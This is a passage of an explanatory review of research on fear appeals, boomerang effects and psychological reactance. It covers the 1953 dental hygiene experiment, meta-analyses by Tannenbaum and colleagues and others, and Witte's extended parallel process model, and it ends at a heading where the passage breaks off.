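# Fear appeals, psychological reactance and boomerang effects in warnings of catastrophe

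## What a fear appeal is and what counts as a backfire

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to make people accept a recommended response. Anti-smoking campaigns and vaccination leaflets use fear appeals, and so do warnings about nuclear war, climate change, and the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Psychologists have tested such messages in experiments since the early 1950s, mostly on health topics, and practitioners still disagree about whether they work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a large review of those experiments, cites the United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as confident that frightening messages persuade, and the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, as convinced that they have the opposite effect.

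### The threat and the recommended response

A typical fear appeal has two parts, as the communication researcher Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes it. One part presents the threat and the other presents something to do about it. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of icy pavements on a university campus. A short message on that theme might run:

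> Falls on ice and snow kill more than 1,500 people a year. The paths on this campus stay icy all winter, and you walk on them every day. Ice cleats grip the ice and prevent falls. They are cheap and slip on over any shoe.

The sentence about deaths concerns severity (how bad the harm would be), and the sentence about the paths concerns susceptibility (how likely the harm is to reach the reader). Together they make up perceived threat. A student in Florida may agree that falls on ice are dangerous and still feel no threat, because paths there rarely ice over.

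The rest of the message concerns efficacy, which also has two components. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, for example, that cleats stop people from slipping. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action. A student who trusts cleats but cannot afford them has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy. In Witte's experience, risk warnings often leave out what to do, and this may be a key reason people react badly to them.

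Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, distinguish threat, which is a feature of the message, from fear, which is a state of the audience. They cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear. Only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected included a direct measure of fear, so most of what psychologists know about "fear" comes from studying messages with alarming content, without measuring whether they frightened people.

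### The dental hygiene experiment of 1953

The dispute began with an experiment about brushing teeth, which Janis and Feshbach (1953) ran at a high school in Greenwich, Connecticut, and reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*. They also had wider uses of fear in mind. Their opening page mentions doctors who urge people to visit cancer clinics and political groups that play up the threat of war.

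Janis and Feshbach prepared a 15-minute illustrated talk in three versions, all with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, and told the pupils in effect that "this can happen to you". The moderate version described the same dangers in a flat, factual way, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. Boster and Mongeau (1984) note in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* that a control group heard a talk about the human eye instead. The 200 pupils filled in questionnaires a week before the talk, straight after it, and a week later.

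The psychologist Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, reprinted the main figures, with 50 pupils in each group:

| Talk | Worried about teeth and gums, before | Worried, after | Changed toward the recommended brushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34% | 76% | 28% |
| Moderate | 24% | 50% | 44% |
| Minimal | 22% | 46% | 50% |
| Human eye (control) | 30% | 38% | 22% |

The strong talk raised worry the most and changed reported brushing the least of the three. It taught the facts at least as well as the others. A week later, Janis and Feshbach presented the pupils with an argument against the talk's main theme, and the minimal group resisted it best. They proposed that the strong talk left pupils with tension that its reassuring advice did not fully relieve, and that this tension motivates people to ignore the threat or play it down.

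Festinger thought this might be right but saw little evidence in the data that the strong talk had aroused strong fear. The only record of the pupils' brushing habits was what they wrote on a form, and those who had heard any of the dental talks had also learned which answers were approved. The numbers are also small, since 28% and 22% represent 14 and 11 pupils.

Later experiments often found the opposite. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, gave talks on roundworm to 1,204 schoolchildren and counted how many wanted to take a drug against it. More of them did when the talk made the harm sound greater and more likely, and when it made the drug sound more effective. However, the milder talks held up better against later counter-arguments, as in 1953. Hewgill and Miller (1965), in *Source Credibility and Response to Fear-Arousing Communications*, found that a highly threatening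 message changed attitudes more than a less threatening one when the speaker was credible. Other researchers found no difference between strong and mild messages, and in 1984 Boster and Mongeau reported that scholars had not agreed on how to reconcile the results.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Brushing properly is a lifelong habit, while taking a drug or getting an injection is done once, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for one-time actions. Laboratories also had no common scale of fear, so one team's "moderate" message might have been another's "low". Another explanation, which Boster and Mongeau attribute to Beck and Frankel, is that people reject a strong message when it depicts a danger they cannot control, and that fear itself has little to do with it. The 1953 experiment varied only the intensity of the talk, so it is not enough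 to choose among these explanations.

Some of the conflict also comes from what researchers chose to measure. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, tried to persuade people to get tetanus injections. Greater fear produced more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions. But people were more likely to get the injection if they had received a specific plan for going. Some fear was also necessary, though its level made no difference. A study that measured only attitudes and intentions would therefore have found the more frightening message more effective.

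### Four results that people call a backfire

The word "backfire" covers at least four results. The mildest is no effect, where people hear the warning and carry on as before, or change no more than they would have after a gentler message. This may waste a campaign's money, but it leaves the audience no worse off.

A boomerang effect is a change opposite to the one a message was meant to produce, measured against people who did not receive it. A warning about smoking boomerangs if it leads people to smoke more than they otherwise would have.

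A message can also have mixed results, improving one outcome and harming another. For example, it might raise concern about a danger while weakening people's belief that anything can be done about it. Supporters and critics of the campaign could then both cite accurate figures.

Finally, a warning can damage the messenger's standing. Psychologists call it source derogation when people deal with a message by lowering their opinion of whoever sent it. The review *Appeal to fear in health care* lists aggressiveness toward the communicator as one of the three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described, along with inattention and avoidance of the topic. Janis and Feshbach's results from the Greenwich pupils give a hint of this. Those who heard the strong talk rated it as more interesting and of higher quality than the others did, but they also disliked it most and complained most about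 its content. A messenger can lose standing this way even when the audience believes the warning, which matters a good deal if the messenger intends to issue another.

In the famous 1953 study, pupils who heard the strong talk changed less than those who heard the milder talks, but slightly more than the control group, who heard a talk about the eye. The comparison with the control group shows that the strong talk was less effective than the milder ones but did not boomerang.

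An invented example shows how misleading a study without a control group can be. Suppose officials in three towns warn of wildfire and ask residents to clear the brush around their houses. In each town they send the warning to a random half of the households and record what share of each half keeps its brush cleared.

| Town | Warned households, before → after | Unwarned households, before → after | Effect of the warning |
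|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% → 34% | 40% → 28% | +6 points |
| B | 40% → 46% | 40% → 54% | −8 points |
| C | 40% → 34% | 40% → 34% | 0 |

The warning boomeranged only in town B, where a nearby fire was already driving people to clear their brush and the warning held some of them back. It succeeded in town A, where a wet summer made everyone careless and the warning slowed the decline in brush clearing. Someone who looked only at the warned households would wrongly conclude that the warning backfired in towns A and C and succeeded in town B.

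Festinger's reanalysis of a real study shows the same need for a comparison group. Researchers gave mothers a pamphlet arguing that toilet training should wait until a child is 24 months old. On average, mothers who read it started training 1.2 months later than they had first said they would, while mothers who had read nothing started 2.0 months later than they had said. Without the second group, the pamphlet would look like a modest success. The pamphlet did change opinions, and that change was still visible six months later, but it did not carry over into what the mothers did.

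### Effect size and meta-analysis

Researchers usually use the effect size d to compare results from different studies, such as one on toothbrushing and one on tetanus injections. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose people rate their intention to act from 0 to 100. The unwarned group averages 50, the warned group averages 56, and individuals typically differ from their group's average by 20 points. Then d is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average warned person scores higher than about 62 of every 100 unwarned people, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. A d of 0.3 is therefore a real but modest effect, and the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

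A meta-analysis calculates the same statistic for each study on a question and averages the results, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the results vary more than chance would produce, the analyst looks for features that separate the strong results from the weak ones, such as the kind of action recommended. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) report in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that earlier meta-analyses of fear appeals found overall effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour ranging from 0.08 to 0.52.

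These averages need careful reading because d depends on the comparison group. Bigsby and Albarracín accepted comparison groups that received no message, a message that was not a fear appeal, or a weaker fear appeal. Applied to the 1953 figures, their formula for turning odds into d gives the strong dental talk an effect of about +0.18 on reported brushing when compared with the control group. When the same 50 pupils are compared with those who heard the minimal talk, d is about −0.52. A negative d is therefore evidence of a boomerang only when the comparison group received no warning.

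Bigsby and Albarracín also pooled outcomes, averaging intentions and behaviour when a study measured both. This is reasonable for comparing how well different kinds of message persuade, but the average doesn't show whether people who intended to act did so. There can be very little evidence on behaviour. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

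### What a warning can change

For warnings of catastrophe, five outcomes need separate accounts:

- belief: whether people think the danger is real, and how likely or severe they judge it to be
- worry: how much the danger troubles them
- policy support: whether they favour laws or treaties meant to reduce it
- action: what they do, from changing a habit to joining a protest or writing to a legislator
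- view of the messenger: whether they trust and like the people who issued the warning

Policy support hardly figures in the dental and tetanus experiments, because people can act on those warnings without new laws. It matters far more for dangers that no single person can avert. None of the five outcomes guarantees another. Of the three Greenwich groups that heard a dental talk, the one that worried most changed its brushing least, and a voter may fully believe a warning and still think poorly of the person who gave it.

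Researchers and other writers take four general positions on such warnings. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals usually work, and they found no circumstances in which they backfire. Witte argues that a frightening warning needs to come with a remedy. In the extended parallel process model, people who see a grave danger and no workable response try to control their fear instead of the danger. According to reactance theory, pressure provokes resistance, because people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become angry, argue back and try to regain it. Some writers on nuclear war and other threats of mass death believe that such threats numb people, who shut out what is too large to take in and live as if it did not exist.

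## The view that fear usually works and seldom backfires

Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, holds that frightening messages persuade people in nearly all circumstances and that no one has identified when they do harm. The argument is that a single experiment with 50 people in each group can easily give the wrong result by chance, and people who remember the striking failures may mistake them for a general pattern. The main evidence is therefore still the 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, including Albarracín.

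In *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois article announcing the results, Albarracín called the effect small, said that fear appeals are no panacea, and recommended also teaching people the skills they need to change.

### How the 2015 meta-analysis worked

Tannenbaum and colleagues screened 430 articles, and 127 met their criteria. Each article had to report an experiment comparing a group that received a message designed to frighten with a group that received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The experiment had to measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour in both groups, and the article had to give enough statistics to calculate d. The team excluded surveys that correlated people's fears with their habits. When an experiment had several groups, they compared the most frightening message with the least frightening alternative, preferring a group that had received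 no message.

The articles covered 248 independent samples and 27,372 people, with an average age of about 23. The university says the experiments took place between 1962 and 2014, but the article's list also includes a 1954 paper by Janis and Feshbach.

Tannenbaum's dissertation, which uses the same data, gives separate results for each outcome. The last column below gives the share of the more frightened group who score above the comparison group's average, again assuming a bell curve.

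| Outcome | Samples | Average d (95% interval) | Share above the comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 110 | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.34) | 59% |
| Intentions | 163 | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | 62% |
| Behaviour | 70 | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.42) | 61% |
| All combined | 248 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) | 61% |

Fear appeals changed behaviour about as much as they changed intentions, although many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. This matters because critics often suspect that fear changes only what people say they will do.

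Albarracín also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which is more than the average effect supports. An effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7, according to the formula the team used to convert odds into d. If 20 people in 100 would have changed anyway, about 30 would change after the fear appeal.

A frightening warning could work better than a milder one and still be worse than silence. The dissertation tests this by splitting the samples according to what the comparison group received. The average effect was between 0.18 and 0.27 when compared with no message, and between 0.21 and 0.29 when compared with a milder fear appeal. Those ranges are too narrow, because the method assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, but both are clearly above zero. This is the best evidence in the meta-analysis against a general boomerang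 effect.

### Whether a message can be too frightening

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how persuasion changes as a message becomes more alarming. In the linear model, the more alarming the message, the more it persuades. In the curvilinear model, which grew out of the Greenwich experiment, persuasion rises up to a moderate level of fear and then falls, because very frightened people stop listening or find fault with the message.

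Laboratories had no common scale of fear, so Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the two models only on the 21 samples in which the same researchers had used at least three levels of intensity. The difference in effect between high-fear and moderate-fear messages was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which supports neither model. The team suggested that the effect of fear levels off, after which more alarming content neither helps nor harms.

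The data don't establish that the strongest messages do no harm. The interval is wide enough that they could be a third of a standard deviation worse than moderate ones, or a quarter of a standard deviation better. The team's conclusion also changed. An earlier version of the analysis, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?*, covered 132 papers and reported that persuasion rose in a straight line with fear.

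Shen and Dillard think most of this research has compared different people when it should have tracked how fear changes within each person. Previous meta-analyses agreed that the people a message frightens most are also the people it persuades most. But the theory behind the 1953 experiment was that a person's fear rises as the speaker describes the danger, then falls as the speaker explains the remedy, and that the relief reinforces the advice. Testing this requires measuring the same person's fear before, during and after the message.

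Shen and Dillard reanalysed a study of a flu vaccination message that had measured fear repeatedly. Fear followed a curve over time, and the shape of the curve predicted how far people were persuaded. People who were afraid of needles had a different curve from everyone else. This is one data set on one vaccine, but a single fear score would not show these differences. Two audiences may be equally frightened on average even if one is relieved by the end of the message and the other is still afraid.

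### Which messages worked better

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested theories about the remedy, the kind of danger, the recommended action and the audience. The main comparisons follow, with the number of samples in brackets.

| What differed | Average d | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the remedy works or is feasible | Included: 0.43 (92) | Absent: 0.21 (154) |
| Danger shown as severe and likely to strike the audience | Both: 0.39 (78) | Neither: 0.12 (17) |
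| Recommended action | Done once: 0.43 (82) | Repeated: 0.21 (166) |
| Culture | Collectivist: 0.47 (29) | Individualist: 0.26 (219) |
| Audience's progress toward the change | Early: 0.30 (150) | Already acting: 0.34 (30) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished a strong prediction, that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement backfires, from a weak one, that it works less well than one with such a statement. The results in the first row fit the weak prediction, since messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect. In the dissertation, 9 of the 154 samples without an efficacy statement showed a statistically significant negative effect, compared with 3 of the 94 with one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

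However, people may already know of a remedy that a message omits. Smokers, for example, know they can quit even if a leaflet doesn't mention it. The result is therefore weak evidence about dangers for which the audience believes no remedy exists. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a less favourable conclusion from six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently.

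The second row tests the stage model in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk* (de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, 2007), which predicts that severity changes attitudes, while a sense of personal vulnerability changes intentions and behaviour. In one of the paper's experiments, a breast cancer message conveyed vulnerability by adding "You also run that risk!" to the statistics. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only severity improved attitudes and, contrary to the model, intentions too. Their effect on behaviour was uncertain, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42. Messages stressing only susceptibility improved intentions and behaviour, but the estimate for attitudes was too imprecise to show a change either way. So telling people how terrible a disaster would be may change their attitudes without leading to much action, unless they also think it could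 happen to them.

Fear appeals had roughly twice the effect on one-time actions as on repeated ones. The difference between cultures was too uncertain for the team to conclude it was real. People who had already started to change responded much like people who had not. Women responded more than men, with d rising by about 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a sample.

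Most of these are comparisons between studies that also differ in many other ways. Researchers did not randomly assign some campaigns to recommend a vaccine and others a diet. Tannenbaum and colleagues make this point and call for experiments that vary these features directly.

### Other reviews

Earlier meta-analyses also found that fear appeals help on average. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, concluded that strong appeals persuade more than weak ones and that people change their behaviour most when a strong appeal comes with a convincing remedy. But they also found that people reacted most defensively when a strong appeal came with a weak remedy. This is compatible with the 2015 results of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who did not analyse defensiveness as an outcome, because a person can feel defensive and still change a little.

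De Hoog and colleagues go further and argue that defensiveness can help a warning persuade. A frightened person looks for reassurance, and this can make them more willing to believe that an offered remedy works.

Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) included only experiments that had succeeded in raising people's sense of risk, measured by how likely or severe they thought the harm was or how they felt about it. The average effect was 0.31 on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour. These figures are close to those of Tannenbaum and colleagues, but Sheeran and colleagues excluded messages that failed to raise people's sense of risk, and a campaigner can't know in advance which messages will fail. Some of the agreement also comes from counting the same experiments again, because Tannenbaum and colleagues searched the reference lists of earlier meta-analyses for studies.

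No newer meta-analysis of similar breadth appears to have replaced the 2015 figures. The 2024 review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers only vaccines. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, it found fear appeals less persuasive for COVID-19 vaccines than for others, such as the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis in the January 2026 issue of *Human Communication Research*, found that messages about what people stand to lose provoked no more reactance than messages about what they stand to gain. That comparison covers only 12 results, and a message about losses is not necessarily frightening.

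### How far the results extend

Of the 245 samples the team could classify, 202 tested messages about personal health. The other 43 had a similar average effect, 0.31, which suggests that the result is not limited to health. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

One of the included studies, Powell (1965), compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation, and found effects of −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each sample had fewer than 30 people, too few to show whether national dangers differ in effect from personal ones, but few other experiments in the collection test this.

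Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about 80% of the samples. They found no sign of a weaker effect in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, which supports the view, but a campaign about a slow danger may need to hold people's attention for years. Participants in an experiment also usually sit through the whole message, whereas a television viewer who finds a warning unbearable can change the channel. Tannenbaum and colleagues expect their results to hold for public campaigns but acknowledge that this needs testing.

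Few of the experiments measured fear itself. In the 71 samples that did, the stronger messages raised it by one standard deviation (d = 1.00), over three times their effect on persuasion. These messages may also have provoked disgust, guilt or anger, so the experiments can't show that fear caused the persuasion.

Publication bias is harder to judge. If journals had rejected disappointing results, published small studies would tend to show larger effects than big ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost no relation between a study's precision and the size of its effect. The 22 samples from dissertations and conference papers had an average effect of 0.32, slightly above the 0.28 for journal articles. Still, only 9% of the articles were unpublished, and when the team requested missing statistics for 39 articles, it obtained usable data for three. These checks also would not reliably detect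 whether researchers had measured several outcomes and reported only those that showed an effect.

### What "no identified circumstances" means

Tannenbaum and colleagues write that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that none of the categories they tested had an average effect reliably below zero. This is strong evidence against the belief that frightening people generally makes them do the opposite of what the message recommends, but it doesn't rule out that particular messages backfire with particular people.

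The results varied far more than chance would produce. About 70 of the 248 samples had a negative effect, and the dissertation counts 12 of these as statistically significant. If fear appeals had no effect anywhere, chance would produce about six significant negative results, and fewer if every true effect were positive. Some of the 12 are therefore probably real. But some comparison groups had received a milder warning, so even the real negative effects are not necessarily boomerangs.

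Fear appeals came close to backfiring in one category, where the message mentioned death and urged people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning or fast driving. Across 18 samples, the average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a substantial backfire.

An average can also hide opposite reactions within a single audience. If a warning moves 30 people toward the recommended action and 10 away from it, the study counts as a success, even if those 10 go on to campaign against the cause. The meta-analysis covers only intentions, behaviour and attitudes toward the danger or its remedy. It has no separate results for fatalism, support for laws or the audience's view of the messenger. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that warnings work better from a respected institution than from a group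 with something to gain, but they couldn't check because most of the articles gave too little information about the source.

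## The view that fear backfires when no remedy is offered

Fear appeals can have a positive average effect and still backfire with some audiences. In 1992, Kim Witte, then a communication researcher at Michigan State University, proposed that this happens when people feel gravely threatened and see no way to protect themselves. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* presented this theory as the extended parallel process model. Witte argued that earlier theories could explain why frightening messages often worked but not why some failed or boomeranged.

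### Two judgements and three outcomes

In the model, a listener makes two judgements in order. *Managing Fear*, a chapter that explains the model, gives the example of a campaign encouraging women with breast problems in rural Bangladesh to go to a clinic for free cancer screening.

A woman who hears the message first judges the threat, meaning how bad the disease would be and how likely she is to have it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant to her, she gives the message no more thought and does nothing. If it seems serious, she then judges efficacy, which is whether screening would help and whether she could get to the clinic. When the message gives no information about efficacy, she relies on her experience and existing beliefs.

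If her sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, she enters danger control and starts planning the visit. If the threat outweighs it, she enters fear control and may avoid thinking about cancer, tell herself that the message is exaggerated, or decide that the speaker is manipulating her. Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines which of the two reactions they have. Witte expects the reactions to interfere, since someone who is denying the threat of AIDS is not asking a partner to use a condom.

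Witte calls the point at which threat overtakes efficacy the critical point. If a speaker makes a danger sound steadily worse while listeners' faith in the remedy stays the same, those with strong faith never reach the critical point and become more and more willing to act. Those with no faith reach it almost at once. Those with moderate faith become more willing for a while, then stop trying to avert the danger and try to manage their fear instead. The model can therefore produce either the straight-line or the curved relationship between fear and persuasion that psychologists had argued over since the 1950s.

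### What the model took from Leventhal and Rogers

Howard Leventhal, who ran the tetanus experiments, proposed in 1970 that danger control and fear control are separate, parallel processes. Janis and Feshbach had assumed that people accept advice because it relieves their fear. In Leventhal's account, people can act against a danger while still afraid, and can calm themselves without becoming safer. Witte kept both processes and added a rule for predicting which one dominates.

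The other main source is protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975 and revised in 1983. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer security warnings, describes the theory's steps. People first weigh the severity of a threat, their vulnerability to it and their fear against the rewards of carrying on as before. They then weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of responding. For instance, a smoker would weigh the danger of cancer against the pleasure of smoking, then the benefits of quitting against the discomfort of withdrawal.

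Witte used Rogers's four beliefs (severity, vulnerability, response efficacy and self-efficacy) as the components of threat and efficacy, and gave fear a larger role as what drives people to reject a message. Witte's diagram has no separate place for rewards and costs. This omission matters for some warnings. A person may believe evacuating would work, feel able to do it, and still refuse because it would cost a week's wages.

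### Four people and the discriminating value

To predict which process dominates in an audience, Witte proposed a formula called the discriminating value:

> discriminating value = Z(efficacy) − Z(threat)

Z is a standardised score, the number of standard deviations a person's total lies above or below the group's average. A positive value predicts danger control, a negative value predicts fear control, and zero is the critical point.

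Suppose a council warns a riverside town about flooding and recommends fitting barriers to doors. Four residents answer four questions about the threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7, so the threat and efficacy totals can each range from 4 to 28. The totals for two of the residents, Ana and Ben, are the ones Witte used in two examples about AIDS.

| Resident | Threat | Efficacy | What the model predicts | Efficacy minus threat, raw | Discriminating value |
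|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 22 | 23 | Danger control: she fits a barrier | +1 | 0 |
| Ben | 22 | 7 | Fear control: he dismisses the warning | −15 | −2 |
| Carla | 8 | 23 | No response | +15 | +2 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | No response | −1 | 0 |

Threat and efficacy scores in this group both average 15, with a spread of 7 for threat and 8 for efficacy. Ana is therefore one spread above average on both, and her discriminating value is 1 − 1 = 0. Ben is one spread above average on threat and one below on efficacy, so his value is −1 − 1 = −2.

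The formula identifies Ben correctly but does badly with the others. Carla gets the highest score for danger control although she sees no danger. Ana and Dev get the same score, although the model predicts that Ana will act and Dev will ignore the warning. The formula makes sense only for people who already feel threatened, so a campaigner would need to check the threat scores first.

Another problem is that standardising sets zero at the group's average, so roughly half of most audiences will get a negative value, however confident they are. Even a town full of experienced flood wardens would split roughly in half. In Witte's two pilot studies, the formula assigned 20 people to danger control and 19 to fear control in one study, and 78 and 67 in the other.

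In the smaller pilot, students read an AIDS prevention message and filled in a questionnaire. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes to using condoms and reported stronger intentions to use them, though the difference in intentions could easily be due to chance. Those with negative values were more inclined to avoid the subject and to feel manipulated. Witte called these results preliminary. They are also correlations, and students who already like condoms probably also think condoms work.

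### Dangers that people dread and do not understand

Witte also applied the model to technological hazards, using the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that the public judges risks largely by how dreadful and unfamiliar they seem. Nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and radioactive waste score high on both. Witte suggests that people feel highly threatened by such hazards and see little they can do about them, the combination most likely to produce fear control.

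After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites, 11% wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. The authorities had tried to make the threat seem smaller when many people wanted to know what to do.

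Radon, a natural gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer, presented the opposite problem. In 1988 United States officials recommended testing in 80 million homes. Tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because most thought their own homes were safe. People who suspected that their own house was badly affected were more willing to test it.

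Witte counts angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as fear control. That is doubtful, because no household can remove the danger alone, and a protest may be a sensible attempt to close the plant. Whether the protest is fear control or danger control depends on the protesters' belief that acting together could succeed, which psychologists call collective efficacy.

### The case that threat without efficacy is useless or harmful

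The psychologists Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think most experiments on fear appeals cannot test the theory. If a frightening leaflet works better than a mild one, the readers may already have felt able to follow its advice, and the result shows nothing about people who feel unable to. A proper test needs four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy.

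The 2013 meta-analysis *Threatening communication* included only experiments with this design that also measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31, and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high, with an effect of 0.71. The paper recommends using threatening messages only when pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. The results also count against campaigns that offer a remedy without describing the danger, because efficacy made no difference when threat was low.

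Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues extended the argument in 2018, and much of the debate that followed concerned the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, a study of an accident prevention programme, reports that Kok and colleagues found the favourable studies of these pictures unconvincing because the researchers had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account. *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (Malouff, 2018), one of seven published commentaries, says that a main basis of their argument is the lack of any convincing experiment in which fear appeals changed behaviour without high self-efficacy. Kok and colleagues concluded that without self-efficacy a threatening message has no effect or may backfire, but studies that ignore self-efficacy can't show that either.

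Some direct evidence of defensiveness comes from earlier experiments described in *Reactions to threatening health messages*. Readers of highly threatening health booklets rated them lower than readers of milder booklets rated theirs, and the threatening booklets reduced readers' sense of risk. Other people, later asked to predict the results, correctly expected the threatening booklets to cause more anxiety but wrongly expected them to raise perceived risk and earn better ratings. Campaigners who rely on intuition could make the same mistake.

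### Evidence that a missing remedy weakens the effect

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked, at about half the strength of those with one. Their samples also include experiments that tested the same threat with and without a convincing remedy. In one of the largest, an anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, the threat's effect on intentions was −0.01 among 277 people in the low-efficacy condition and 0.81 among 278 in the high-efficacy condition. This closely matches the pattern Peters and colleagues found.

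In some smaller experiments, threat seems to backfire when efficacy is low. When Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help, the effect of threat was −0.60 with low efficacy and 1.40 with high efficacy. Self and Rogers found −0.55 and 0.64. But these conditions had only 22 and 42 people respectively, and both negative figures are compatible with no effect.

In a 2022 meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, Bigsby and Albarracín examined which kind of efficacy information helps. They coded each fear appeal by whether it supported the remedy, cast doubt on it or left it out. The outcome was intentions, behaviour or an average of the two.

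| Information in the fear appeal | Average d (comparisons) |
|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 (81) |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 (60) |
| The remedy may not work | 0.23 (17) |
| You can do it | 0.29 (44) |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 (104) |
| It will be hard to do | 0.09 (10) |

Fear appeals had a stronger effect when they stated that the remedy works (response efficacy), but telling people they could carry it out (self-efficacy) made no difference. This contradicts Witte's model, which requires people to believe both. The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, by Witte and Allen, had found that the two kinds of information were similarly persuasive, with effects on behaviour of 0.26 for response efficacy and 0.25 for self-efficacy.

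Bigsby and Albarracín then examined 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in a frightening message. Adding this information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 on average. Messages about response efficacy alone did about as well (0.73) as messages about both response efficacy and self-efficacy (0.81). These effects are large partly because some comparison groups read that the remedy was difficult or unreliable.

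Only one study in their collection, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, and its results fit no theory well. A message about the risks of not exercising raised intentions to exercise by 1.42 when it had no efficacy information and by 1.22 when it had both kinds. The effect was −0.11 when it had self-efficacy information alone. Each figure comes from 40 people.

The self-efficacy result may also reflect how hard it is to give people confidence by telling them they can do something. Sheeran and colleagues sorted studies by whether they had succeeded in changing people's beliefs. Interventions that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. The two groups of studies covered different topics, so the gap may have other causes, but it suggests that raising self-efficacy matters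 more than including statements about it in a message. A warning that recommends a difficult action may need to teach people how to do it.

### Where the two camps part

Both camps agree that a frightening message works better when people believe in the remedy. They disagree partly about which studies count as evidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues used 248 samples, but those with and without efficacy statements came mostly from different experiments on different topics. Peters and colleagues compared groups within the same experiments, which is a much cleaner test of the theory, but their six studies are too few to show how far the result extends to other topics and audiences.

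Some of this difference in numbers comes from the choice of outcome. Peters and colleagues required a measure of behaviour, which excludes Wong and Cappella's large study because it measured only intentions. Tannenbaum and colleagues also accepted attitudes and intentions, and Bigsby and Albarracín accepted intentions. Campaigners who want people to act have good reason to prefer studies that measure behaviour, but requiring this discards most of the available evidence.

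The remaining dispute is whether low efficacy cancels the effect of fear or reverses it. The 2013 meta-analysis supports cancellation, since it found no reliable effect of threat when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues, however, cite it as finding negative effects, while Bigsby and Albarracín describe its overall effect on behaviour, 0.11, as null. The most direct test of a reversal comes from eight comparisons in which frightening messages cast doubt both on whether the remedy worked and on whether people could carry it out. The average effect was still positive, at 0.17.

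Witte's theory also does not require behaviour to reverse. Witte defines rejection as avoidance, minimising the message and feeling manipulated. Someone who reacts in these ways may still behave as before, in which case an experiment that measures only behaviour would record no effect.

### Whether any result could refute the model

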